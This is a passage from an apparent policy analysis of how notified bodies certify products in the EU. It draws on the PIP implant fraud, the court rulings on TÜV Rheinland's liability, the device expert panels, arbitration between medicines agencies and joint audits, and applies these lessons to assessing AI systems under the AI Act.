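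Only one notified body assessed the implants, so this was not a split verdict. A second body would probably have approved the same file, since the file described the right gel. The closest thing to a dissenting verdict, mentioned by one French court, came in May 2000, when the United States refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants. But the refusal came two years before PIP changed the gel, and TÜV Rheinland said nobody had told it about the decision.

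### Who was responsible for missing the fraud?

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National courts therefore had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

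PIP had deleted industrial silicone from its purchase records but had not falsified the entries for Nusil gel. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. Auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The judges accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

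TÜV Rheinland replied that matching gel orders to output across PIP's many products was complicated accounting, and that it had to do this only if it already had grounds for suspicion. It also argued that PIP's implants had not ruptured unusually often before late 2009. These are reasonable points about how hard the fraud was to detect, but a complete absence of gel orders is easier to notice than a modest shortfall.

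French appeal courts disagreed before the case reached France's top court. In January 2021 the Versailles court sided with TÜV Rheinland. A month later the Aix-en-Provence court ruled against it (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Aix court admitted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model. In May 2021 the Paris court held TÜV Rheinland partly liable, which TÜV Rheinland said contradicted both the Versailles ruling and the EU court's.

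In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties but overturned the order to pay for all the damage. The Aix court had dated the consequences of the breach from April 2001, before the fraud began. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reports that the Cour de cassation overturned judgments from all three appeal courts in whole or in part, and that the dispute went to the appeal court in Lyon.

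In January 2024 another ruling ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, say two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, confirmed that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

German claimants fared much worse. In the 2020 case, a health insurer sought €50,287 from TÜV Rheinland for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and its notified body. But it held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a body that breaks them may owe compensation. It sent the case back without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had broken them.

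That ruling did not lead to a victory for patients. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that the last German claim failed in September 2023, after courts there had decided in the company's favour more than 240 times, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also dismissed claims. It cites the Bundesgerichtshof's 2017 judgment but omits the 2020 one, which had kept liability possible. A woman's chance of compensation depended heavily on where she sued, although every court applied the same EU rules.

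### The reforms after PIP

The European Commission responded by recommending that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits. It acknowledged in the recommendation's preamble, in the text published by Lexaris, that there was no established practice for them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then required such audits at least once every five years. Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of device law.

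Despite the reforms, an article in the French medical journal Prescrire called CE marking insufficient protection and predicted that the notified bodies' new powers would take years to have an effect. Outsiders have to trust an assessor when they cannot see the evidence, and the article complained that one French notified body had refused to share any information, citing its contract with the manufacturer.

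The EU may now weaken the most relevant reform, unannounced audits. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from July 2026, warns that the Commission's planned changes to device law would largely abolish them. The association's members, which include TÜV Rheinland, earn money from audits. But the PIP case supports its argument, because the company could hide the industrial silicone only when it knew auditors were coming.

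An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and giving customers a cheaper one. An assessor could sometimes catch this without a site visit by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of its original tests.

### What a distrustful country can do

Under the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority cannot ban a system just because it distrusts the notified body that certified it. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the authority must have "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then check the system against all the Act's requirements. Anyone who suspects a breach can file a complaint, which the authority must take into account.

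If the authority finds that the system does not comply, the procedure has up to four steps:

1. The authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, within 15 working days at most, and informs the notified body.
2. If the company does not act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the restriction counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too.
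4. If anyone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. It either upholds the restriction, which then applies throughout the EU, or makes the country lift it.

The last two deadlines fall to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits. For AI in medical devices and some other products, the product law's procedure applies instead if it gives equivalent protection.

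An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority must consult the national body that protects fundamental rights, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified. This power could be useful when the Act's wording is so open to interpretation that the authority can't show the notified body was wrong.

The most lenient notified body's verdict can decide whether a system goes on sale. Once it is on sale, the strictest national authority can have its restriction upheld if nobody objects. A lack of objections doesn't necessarily mean that other authorities agree, because an understaffed authority may not manage to examine the system within three months.

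Frequent restrictions would undo the single market. If each of the 27 national authorities independently restricted 1% of certified systems, about 24% of systems would face a restriction in at least one country (1 − 0.99²⁷). At 5%, about 75% would. With 1,000 certified systems, the 1% rate would produce about 270 national restrictions. By comparison, medicines agencies sent 105 disputes to arbitration in eight years.

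If national authorities often restricted certified systems, providers would probably start asking them for informal approval before each launch, or avoid the countries most likely to object. A certificate would then no longer give reliable access to the whole EU, and small countries might wait longest for new products. Occasional restrictions should instead increase trust in certificates, because an authority can accept foreign certificates more easily if it knows it can stop a dangerous system.

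### Do labels raise trust in AI?

Evidence is mixed on whether certificates make people trust AI more. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) studied software that invests people's money. It suggests that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, does little to raise the trust users report but may affect how much they invest. If so, surveys could miss part of a certificate's influence.

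The earlier research that study cites is also inconsistent. Seals on shopping websites raised customers' trust and eased their concerns in one case, but in another, labels had no effect, perhaps because people did not know what they meant. Research from 2024 found no effect from AI certification labels. Labels may help only when people do not already trust a system enough.

Trust may also depend on who issues the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants liked the idea of a central body for AI labels. One said "there must be something centralized", so that companies could not invent their own. But interviewees also raised doubts that a central issuer would not remove. They made 20 sceptical remarks about AI in general and 8 about regulation, and some worried that technical labels would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

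*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark images as AI-generated, found that participants' trust was fragile once mislabelling occurred. This is the closest evidence on what happens when labels prove unreliable, but a wrong label on a picture is easier to see than a wrong certificate, and users of such labels are not deciding whether to buy a medical product. The finding makes it plausible that a publicised false pass would harm trust in other certificates, but it does not show how two conflicting assessments would affect buyers.

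Researchers could test how split verdicts affect trust fairly cheaply by showing hospital buyers the same diagnostic software with one pass, two passes, or a pass and a refusal, and asking how much they would pay. Of the buyers shown the split verdict, some should also see each assessor's reasons, and others should learn that a third assessor had resolved the dispute. The researchers could then ask about a different product certified by the same bodies to see whether distrust spreads.

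### Can visible disagreement increase trust?

Some disagreement may reassure buyers, because it shows that assessors are not copying one another, all relying on the same weak test, or approving whatever their clients submit.

The earlier example partly supports this argument. Suppose two assessors with the same error rates independently examine each of the 1,000 systems. Both will pass about 812 sound systems and one unsafe one, so only 0.12% of the systems with two passes are unsafe. About 104 systems will receive split verdicts, and 17% of those are unsafe. A buyer should therefore trust a system with a split verdict less than one that nobody has assessed. But a system that both assessors passed is only about a tenth as likely to be unsafe as one that was examined and passed by a single assessor.

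Publishing disagreements could therefore reduce trust in the disputed systems while increasing it in the rest. This depends on the assessors being independent and competent. If they disagree because one is careless, a split verdict is a reason to distrust that assessor's other certificates too. Buyers would need the reasons for each verdict to tell whether carelessness caused the disagreement. A provider might also use a history of disagreement to dismiss a justified refusal.

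European buyers will rarely be able to make such a comparison, because they will normally see only one verdict on each system.

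## Would a central panel settle disagreements?

A central panel can settle a disagreement if the case reaches it and its decision is binding. The EU's expert panels for medical devices receive files on only some high-risk devices and have given opinions on about one in nine of those files, and notified bodies may reject their advice. Medicines law provides binding decisions, but it relies either on agencies that can object to one another's assessments or on a full central review of every application.

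Central panels come in three designs. An advisory panel comments on an assessor's work and leaves the decision to the assessor. An arbitration panel decides only disputed cases. A deciding panel replaces the separate assessors and judges every product. The EU uses advisory panels for medical devices, arbitration when national medicines agencies cannot agree, and central decisions for most of the newest medicines.

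### How notified bodies consult the device panels

Notified bodies must consult a panel about class III implants and about class IIb devices that administer or remove medicines. The European Medicines Agency's *High-risk medical devices* gives pacemakers, artificial joints and breast implants as examples of the first group, and infusion pumps and ventilators as examples of the second. Software that marks suspected tumours on scans belongs to neither group, so this procedure does not cover it.

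There are three exemptions. A body need not consult a panel when it renews a certificate, when a manufacturer has modified its own earlier device without making the balance of benefits and risks worse, or when the clinical evaluation follows an EU common specification for that kind of device. For all other devices in the two groups, the European Medicines Agency's *Working instructions for Notified Bodies on the application of Article 54* (2023) and the Medical Device Regulation lay down these steps:

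1. The notified body assesses the manufacturer's clinical evidence. It sends its report to the panels' secretariat at the European Medicines Agency, along with the manufacturer's clinical evaluation and its plan for following patients after sale.
2. The secretariat checks that the file is complete and looks for experts without conflicts of interest.
3. Two screening experts decide whether the file needs an opinion. They consider how new the device is, whether this kind of device raises serious health concerns, and whether reports of serious incidents have increased. If they decide against an opinion, they must say so within 21 days.
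4. Otherwise, specialists in the relevant medical field write an opinion within 60 days of receiving the file. If they miss the deadline, the notified body may go ahead without it.
5. The notified body considers the opinion. It may then limit how long the certificate lasts, advise the manufacturer to restrict the device to certain patients, or ask for a further study. If it rejects any of the advice, it must justify this in full.

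The panel reviews only the clinical part of the notified body's work. It would probably not have exposed the PIP fraud, for example, because PIP's file described the right silicone gel.

According to the instructions, the agency publishes both the opinion and any justification for rejecting it. But Team-NB complains in *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) that the justifications do not appear with the opinions. The opinions now come out only after certification has ended, as the European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the first Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2024) explains. If Team-NB is right, a hospital can read the panel's criticism of a device but not the notified body's answer to it.

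### What the panels have found

The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2024* and the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025* give the panels' workload:

| Year | Files screened | Opinions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 |
| Total | 277 | 31 |

The text of the 2025 edition gives slightly lower numbers for that year, with 115 files screened and 11 found to need an opinion. On either count, the panels commented on about 11% of files over the five years. The screening experts decided only that the other 89% did not need an opinion, which does not mean that the panels agreed with the notified body about those files.

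The panel did not fully agree with the notified body in any of the first ten published opinions, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2023). Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reports that most of the opinions asked for more clinical data and a review of the device's risks. The screening experts mostly pick out novel devices, for which the evidence is often thin, so the panels would probably have found less to criticise in the other files. Still, some disagreement in all ten cases suggests that the panels' specialists expect more evidence than notified bodies do. For orthopaedic implants, the European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) attributes frequent differences between panels and notified bodies to incomplete long-term follow-up, too little data on durability and inconsistent datasets.

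It is unclear how often an opinion has changed a certificate. Panel experts receive no feedback on what happened to their recommendations. As of 21 August 2026, notified bodies had not finished assessing 16 devices on which a panel had given an opinion (European Medicines Agency, 2026). Eleven of the 16 opinions were from 2025, when the panels completed only 14, and eight were more than 15 months old. The list does not include reasons for the delays. Manufacturers may be gathering the extra data that the panels wanted, in which case the advice has had a considerable effect, but the files may also have had other problems.

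The panels may also influence the assessment of devices they never comment on. Notified bodies said at the December 2025 workshop that, when in doubt, they often ask manufacturers for stronger evidence to reduce the risk of a disagreement. This could bring lenient bodies closer to strict ones, but it could equally make strict ones stricter.

The opinions are less useful as a guide to later cases. At the same workshop, the experts said that each opinion concerned a particular device and could not serve as a general benchmark. Notified bodies complained that some criticisms were too broad to act on and that they could not ask what the panel meant. The European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the 2nd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) reports that regular meetings during the consultation helped, but that the 60-day limit left no time for another round of clarification. An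 opinion may therefore improve one certificate without making 50 notified bodies more consistent with each other.

The published opinions name the notified body, which could help to compare assessors. Four of the six opinions on heart and circulation devices listed by the European Commission name the same body, but that body may simply assess more novel heart devices than the others.

### Arbitration when nobody can object

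Device law already has EU-level procedures for disputes about whether a product is a device and which risk class it belongs to. The European Commission's evaluation of the device rules (2025) found that nobody had used them. National authorities had instead tried the non-binding Helsinki procedure, which took 347 days on average. The Commission blamed a lack of staff and the non-binding outcome, which gave countries little reason to take part.

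Arbitration between medicines agencies works better because it has a deadline and a binding outcome. It also takes less work than a full central review of every application, because only about 1% of joint applications went to arbitration between 2006 and 2013.

But it depends on agencies being able to object to one another's assessments, which notified bodies cannot do. If the EU set up an arbitration panel for AI certificates, most cases would probably come from providers whose systems had failed, because a provider that received a false pass would have no reason to complain.

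Letting providers appeal refusals to a central panel could make the market less safe. In the earlier example, a notified body passes 95% of 900 sound systems and 10% of 100 unsafe ones, so it refuses 45 sound systems and 90 unsafe ones. If all 135 refused providers appeal to a panel that is as accurate as the notified body, and whose errors are independent of the notified body's, the panel would correct about 43 of the 45 false refusals. But it would also pass about 9 of the 90 unsafe systems, which would raise the number of unsafe systems on the market from 10 to 19.

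An arbitration panel would therefore also need to hear challenges to approvals. National market surveillance authorities or a notified body that had earlier refused the same system could bring them.

### One decision for the whole EU

The European Commission's *Evaluation Staff Working Document* describes the centralised procedure for medicines as a single application, evaluation and authorisation, which the Commission grants for the whole EU. The same committee that arbitrates between national agencies does the scientific work. Its members come from those agencies, and two of them lead the assessment of each application. Members who disagree with the majority can have their reasons attached to the committee's opinion. Disagreement therefore still occurs, but the committee deals with it before the medicine goes on sale.

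The centralised procedure is not necessarily slower. The committee has 210 days, not counting pauses for the company to answer questions, and the Commission then decides. A decentralised application also takes up to 210 days before any dispute, and a dispute can add 120 more.

| Design | Speed | Cost | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on devices | 60 days for an opinion, but certification may take more than a year longer | Screening of every qualifying file, and opinions on about 11% | The notified body may reject the advice if it gives reasons |
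| Arbitration on medicines | 60 days of talks and 60 for an opinion, plus pauses | Only disputed applications, about 1% | Binding on the countries involved |
| Central decision on medicines | 210 days plus pauses and the Commission's decision | A full assessment of every application | Binding throughout the EU |

A central decision prevents split verdicts within the EU, but it does not ensure that the verdict is right. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA both make central decisions, yet they differed on about ten of the 107 applications they compared.

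The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents medical societies, wants a similar system for devices, with the European Medicines Agency as the central scientific authority. It argues that fragmented advice from national authorities and notified bodies causes duplication and unpredictability.

### The AI Office as assessor

The AI Act now has a central assessor of its own for a few systems. Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk systems that it supervises. The Office supervises two kinds of system:

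- systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves

The first kind excludes AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, as well as AI for critical infrastructure and the courts. It also excludes some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

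The new rule will mostly affect biometric systems, because few other systems that the Office supervises will need an outside assessment. Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to detect callers' emotions from their voices. If it has not fully applied harmonised standards, it will have to apply to the Commission for an assessment. A start-up that builds the same product on another company's model will choose its own notified body.

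The Commission must entrust the testing to a notified body, not the AI Office. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

This should make assessor shopping much harder, because providers can no longer choose a lenient body, so leniency no longer helps a body win this work. Direct payment by the provider also matters less when the provider does not choose the body. However, a body that wants more of this work now has a reason to please the Commission.

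Under the rule, two bodies that would disagree about a system today would still disagree, and the provider's result would depend on which one the Commission picked. The article does not specify how the Commission should choose, and it does not require random assignment or a second assessment. The Commission could reduce the variation by giving the bodies detailed instructions. It could also send every system to one body, but then any weakness in that body's methods would affect every assessment.

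The AI Office also enforces the Act for these systems after they go on sale. If a certified system turns out to be dangerous, the Office may have to investigate an assessment it was responsible for. It can appoint independent experts to help, which would be sensible in such cases.

### The December 2025 device proposal

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges calls for more centralised governance but keeps the decentralised system. The Commission estimated that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not prepare an impact assessment, which it considered unnecessary and inappropriate given the urgency.

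Notified bodies would have to consult a panel only about class III implants, according to the summary of changes that the Council of the European Union circulated, though the Commission could add other kinds of device later. Limiting consultation to these implants would remove relatively few files, since only three of the first 24 concerned infusion pumps and similar devices. A new exemption for devices whose clinical evaluation follows a harmonised standard could remove more. Team-NB objects that such standards may not cover every clinical claim a manufacturer makes.

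Under the proposal, the panels could also advise on whether a product is a medical device and which class it belongs to, and they would decide which devices qualify for faster review because they are breakthroughs or treat rare conditions. National authorities would still decide classification but would have to give the panel's opinion "utmost consideration". This could help with AI, because much of the disagreement about medical software concerns its risk class. However, the proposal would also put some software in a lower class, which could mean less outside review.

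The national authority would act as an ombudsperson in disputes between a manufacturer and its notified body. This could correct some false refusals, but a manufacturer is unlikely to report a false pass.

The biggest change for AI-based devices is a move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would exempt them from most of the Act's direct requirements, as has already happened with machinery. The Commission could add AI requirements to device law where needed. Notified bodies assessing these devices would still have to meet the AI Act's rules on competence and independence. Until the Commission added those requirements, assessors would have fewer common rules on matters such as training data and human oversight, so their verdicts might vary more.

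The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a final text. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left medical devices in Section A.

### Delay, expertise and political pressure

Critics of central panels worry about delay. Team-NB points out that manufacturers first hear from the device panels at the end of the assessment, when a request for new data is most disruptive. It would like the manufacturer, the notified body and the panel to meet before the manufacturer submits its file. Team-NB represents the bodies whose work the panels criticise, but the long-pending cases suggest that its concern is justified. Panels already advise some manufacturers earlier, and completed 17 such procedures in 2024 and nine in 2025. However, experts who helped to plan a study may find it harder to criticise the result.

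A shortage of experts is probably the most serious obstacle to a panel that decides every case. Notified bodies had issued 5,121 product certificates under the Medical Device Regulation by June 2025, more than 150 times the number of opinions the panels completed in five years. Many of those certificates were renewals or changes, which take less work, but the gap is still very large. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further, because panel advisers may not have financial or other interests in the device industry or a notified body. Team-NB wants notified bodies' staff to join the panels as individuals and stay out of cases that involve their employer. That would provide more experts but make the panels less independent of the assessors they review.

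The best AI experts may work for the companies whose systems need assessing. A central panel could make better use of independent experts than dozens of notified bodies competing to hire them. This is a good argument for centralising the hardest technical questions, even if notified bodies keep the routine work.

Political pressure is harder to assess. A company that wants an easier verdict would have only one institution to lobby, and the Commission, which would probably run the panel, also wants to make European industry more competitive. Notified bodies face pressure too, because they depend on clients' fees. Medicines law partly guards against political pressure by separating the committee's scientific opinion from the Commission's decision, so outsiders can see when the Commission departs from the scientists' advice. An AI panel could work the same way if it published its opinions promptly.

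Finally, a central panel could apply the same mistake everywhere. If it overlooked a weakness in face recognition, there would be no second assessor to notice it. This is a strong objection to a panel that decides every case, but a much weaker one to a panel that reviews a selection of verdicts by separate bodies.

### Which cases a panel should review

A panel could concentrate on systems that one notified body has refused and another has passed. Notified bodies must already tell one another about refusals, so the second body could be required to send its file to the panel before issuing a certificate.

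Suppose the 135 providers refused in the earlier example apply to a second notified body instead of appealing to a panel. If it is as accurate as the first, it will pass about 52 of their systems, including 9 unsafe ones. An equally accurate panel reviewing those 52 would block about 8 of the 9 unsafe systems and about 2 of the 43 sound ones. It would review only about 5% of the original 1,000 systems. The benefit would be smaller if the panel tended to make the same mistakes as the notified bodies.

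This would not catch a provider that went straight to a lenient body and passed the first time. For those cases, the panel could review a random sample of certificates. A 10% sample would find only about one of the 10 unsafe systems that passed on the first attempt, so it would offer little protection. It would be more useful for comparing notified bodies, particularly if the panel reviewed extra files from new bodies and from those that rarely refuse certificates.

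In both cases the panel should explain its decisions in terms that apply to other systems. For example, if it rejects face recognition software because the test images included too few old people, it could say how many a similar test should include. Every notified body could then use that figure in its next assessment. The device panels have so far declined to give this kind of guidance.

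## Do joint audits make assessors more alike?

Joint audits have probably made Europe's medical device notified bodies more alike in staffing, independence and procedures, but there is little evidence that they have made the bodies' verdicts more alike.

In a joint audit, which device law calls a joint assessment, a team from several countries and the European Commission inspects a notified body to see whether it can do its job properly. A central panel instead checks the decisions that assessors make.

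### One careless authority affects every country

Because every certificate is valid throughout the EU, a national authority that supervises its notified bodies carelessly also puts patients in other countries at risk. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), a progress report on the reforms that followed the PIP scandal, describes "significant divergences" in how countries designated and monitored their bodies. The preamble to a 2013 Commission regulation adds that authorities inspected their bodies at different intervals.

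The Commission first asked the national authorities to reassess the bodies they had designated. By the end of 2012, nearly every country with bodies for high-risk devices had done so and confirmed their designations. At least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed a body's scope, and one body had asked to give up its designation. Yet when outsiders joined the inspections in 2013, the joint teams found faults in every body they visited. The national authorities had presumably missed or tolerated some of these faults, though the joint teams may also have applied a higher standard.

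### The audits of 2013 and 2014

Each team included staff from the national authority, experts from other countries' authorities and inspectors from the European Commission's Food and Veterinary Office. The audits were voluntary because the law did not yet provide for them. Between February 2013 and May 2014, teams audited at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had such bodies. A later Commission web page gives a final count of 25 audits in 23 countries by November 2014.

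The trade journalist Maxwell (2013) reports in *Notified bodies dropping like flies* that the teams aimed to audit one body per country and a mix of small and large, old and new ones. The sample was therefore broad but not representative. With 25 audits in 23 countries, the teams can have visited at most three of Germany's 14 bodies.

The teams found 5 to 20 faults in each body. In about half the countries, the body they visited had 1 to 6 major faults. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and weak sampling of technical files for medium-risk devices. Even so, an interim report on the audits called compliance "generally satisfactory", according to FDAnews' *EU is ‘Raising the Bar’ on Notified Bodies, Joint Audits Report Shows*.

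Every body had to correct its faults to keep its designation. In serious cases, authorities suspended a body or narrowed its scope, and sometimes also required it to reassess all its certificates. The European Commission reports that one body lost its designation completely, but does not give the number of suspensions and restrictions.

By October 2013, when teams had audited 12 bodies, Maxwell had found four bodies in the EU's public database that had lost a designation and one that was suspended. This fits the Commission's figure, because a body could lose its designation under one device directive and keep it under another, and some bodies gave theirs up voluntarily. One of the four was EVPU, the Slovak body that had provisionally approved the reporters' fictitious hip implant, but it lost its designation for active implants such as pacemakers, a category that excludes artificial hips.

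The database also left out lighter penalties, such as a ban on taking new clients, so the number of bodies that the audits restricted is unknown.

### From 75 bodies to about 50

The number of notified bodies fell by about a third after 2013, although the available counts do not cover exactly the same group. The 2020 figures come from *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020). The 2025 and 2026 figures come from the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) and the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026).

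| Date | Bodies | Which bodies the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 75 | Main device directive, including bodies in Turkey, Switzerland and Australia |
| December 2020 | 49 | Old directives, excluding Turkey |
| December 2020 | 18 | Already designated under the Medical Device Regulation |
| October 2025 | 51 | Medical Device Regulation |
| 2026 survey | 53 | Medical Device Regulation, the related regulation on diagnostic tests, or both |

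Joint audits do not explain the whole fall. Five of the 75 bodies were British, and the United Kingdom has since left the EU. Several others stopped work in 2013 before anyone had announced a joint audit of them, perhaps because they expected to fail one or did not think the extra work was worthwhile.

By December 2020, 44 of the 49 remaining bodies had applied for designation under the new Medical Device Regulation. Only six of the 51 bodies in October 2025 had not held a designation under the old directives. The regulation therefore mostly subjected existing assessors to re-examination and brought in few new ones.

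### Joint assessment under the Medical Device Regulation

The Commission made joint assessment compulsory for new and renewed designations in September 2013. By April 2014 teams had carried out five such assessments, one of which led to the rejection of a new applicant. The Medical Device Regulation kept the system and set out the procedure in more detail. In the European Union's text, it works as follows:

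1. The national authority reviews the application and sends a preliminary report to the Commission.
2. The Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, appoint a team within 14 days. The team normally has three members, a coordinator from the Commission and two experts from other member states.
3. The team has 90 days to review the documents. It then visits the applicant together with the national authority, which leads the visit.
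4. The applicant writes a correction plan that identifies the cause of each fault and sets dates for fixing it. The authority assesses the plan and forwards it to the team, which can ask for changes.
5. The authority writes its final report. The team gives an opinion on it within 21 days, and the coordination group makes a recommendation within another 42.
6. The authority decides and notifies the other countries, which have 28 days to object.

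The home country makes the final decision. If the coordination group supports an objection, the country must respond in writing, but it can still uphold the designation. The joint team can therefore expose a weak applicant but cannot block its designation.

This procedure has taken much longer than planned. Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process* reported early guidance that implied a wait of about 20 months. The European Commission's evaluation found an average of 1,041 days, or about 34 months, though the most recent body to succeed took 745 days. The joint team does not seem to be the main cause of the delay, because the applicant and its national authority were responsible for the two slowest stages. These were the checks on the correction plan, with a median of 245 days, and the wait between the team's opinion on that plan and the authority's decision, with a median of 197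 days.

Designated bodies must also undergo full joint reassessments, which the regulation originally required after three years and then every four years. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes draft rules that would lengthen both intervals to five years. Between reassessments, each national authority monitors its own bodies without direct central oversight, so differences that a joint assessment has reduced can grow again.

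### Which questions kept coming up

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025) collects points of interpretation that arose during joint assessments. Several concern the difference between explaining the rules and selling advice. A notified body may tell a manufacturer which requirements apply but not how to meet them, and it may run training courses that are open to the public but not ones tailored to a client. The group rewrote its answers on consultancy and conflicts of interest in the fifth revision, in February 2025, which suggests that notified bodies and authorities still disagreed about them.

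Other answers concern staff:

- A body needs at least one authorised person for each type of device and each role when it first applies, and two by its reassessment.
- A reviewer whose only relevant experience comes from notified bodies should normally have carried out at least five full file assessments over at least two years.
- People who make the final decision on certificates must be the body's own employees, and staff on loan from another company do not count.
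- Bonuses may be a problem even if they depend only on the average result of many assessments.

These rules should make bodies more alike in competence and independence. They do not settle how much clinical evidence a new heart valve needs.

One answer could even help a lenient verdict survive. When a manufacturer moves voluntarily to another notified body, the new body may issue a product certificate without a comprehensive review if the documents it receives raise no concerns. This saves work when the first assessment was good. But if the old body missed a problem, the problem may not appear in its documents, and the new body takes full responsibility for a verdict it has not properly checked.

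### Better assessors can still disagree

Removing the weakest bodies reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it. Suppose two notified bodies each miss 10% of unsafe devices, a third misses 40%, and their errors are independent. The weak body and either of the better ones would disagree on 42% of unsafe devices (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4). If an audit closes the weak body, the remaining two would still disagree on 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Patients would be much safer, but a provider refused by one body would still have some chance of approval from the other.

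A proper test would have several bodies judge the same files before and after a joint audit, but no published study seems to have done this.

The evidence on bodies' behaviour is indirect. Of the 22 bodies that joint teams audited in the year to February 2014, only five had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. By April 2014, most of the 42 bodies at a series of meetings were trying out such visits or had begun making them. But the Commission had formally recommended unannounced visits in September 2013, and national authorities had passed the request on. The bodies probably made this large change because of that clear instruction, whether or not a joint team had audited them.

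SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015) reports that notified bodies withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014, for reasons such as serious faults and manufacturers' refusal to undergo an audit. This could mean that the joint audits had made the bodies stricter, but showing whether strictness had increased or become more even would require figures for earlier years and for each body.

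Opinions differ on whether the audits worked. Gert Bos, then president of Team-NB, told Maxwell that tighter supervision "greatly enhances the performance of notified bodies". He was also arguing that this supervision removed the need for the European Medicines Agency to help designate bodies for the riskiest devices. After several more years of audits, the European Commission, which took part in them, concluded that they had helped countries interpret the designation criteria more consistently.

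The European Commission was more critical in 2025, finding that notified bodies' assessments were not yet as harmonised as the Medical Device Regulation intended. It attributed this partly to differences between the authorities that supervise them. Companies it consulted tended to disagree that assessments had become more consistent than under the old directives. Companies unhappy with stricter rules may have been more likely to respond, so these views are weak evidence of a decline. The Commission's two conclusions can both be true, because countries may agree on what makes a notified body competent while competent bodies still judge files differently.

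Joint teams may not be very consistent either. The number of faults raised during designation varies considerably between countries, and the home authority leads each visit. A body with 20 recorded faults may therefore be worse than one with five, or it may have had stricter inspectors. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) gives authorities and teams common guidance, which should help make them more consistent.

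More detailed rules on how bodies carry out assessments might make their verdicts more alike than further inspections would. The Commission published a draft regulation on this in December 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026).

### A common scale for faults

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already use common rules for grading faults. In their Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditing company inspects a manufacturer's quality management system once, and all five regulators can rely on the result.

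Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5 by a fixed formula. A fault starts at 1 if it affects device safety or performance only indirectly, as poor document control does, and at 3 if it affects them directly, as a gap in design checks does. The auditor adds a point if the same fault appeared in a recent audit, another if the company lacks a required written procedure, and another if faulty devices reached the market. The maximum is 5. A new fault in design checks at a company without a required written procedure should therefore receive a 4 from every auditor.

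The formula leaves little room for disagreement about how serious a fault is, but two auditors may still notice different faults. It also applies to the manufacturer's quality system, so it cannot be used to judge whether the clinical evidence for a device is good enough. For AI, a similar scale could standardise how assessors treat missing test records or an untested software update, but it would be less useful for deciding whether training data are "sufficiently representative".

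The EU is only an observer in the program, but 13 of its notified bodies also audit for it. They have issued more than 1,600 EU certificates after audits that covered both systems, according to the European Commission. These certificates show that combined audits are practical, but not that different bodies would find the same faults in the same company.

### Does joint assessment apply to AI?

The AI Act does not set up its own joint teams. A single notifying authority examines each applicant. After it notifies the Commission and the other member states, they have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if the authority relied on other evidence.

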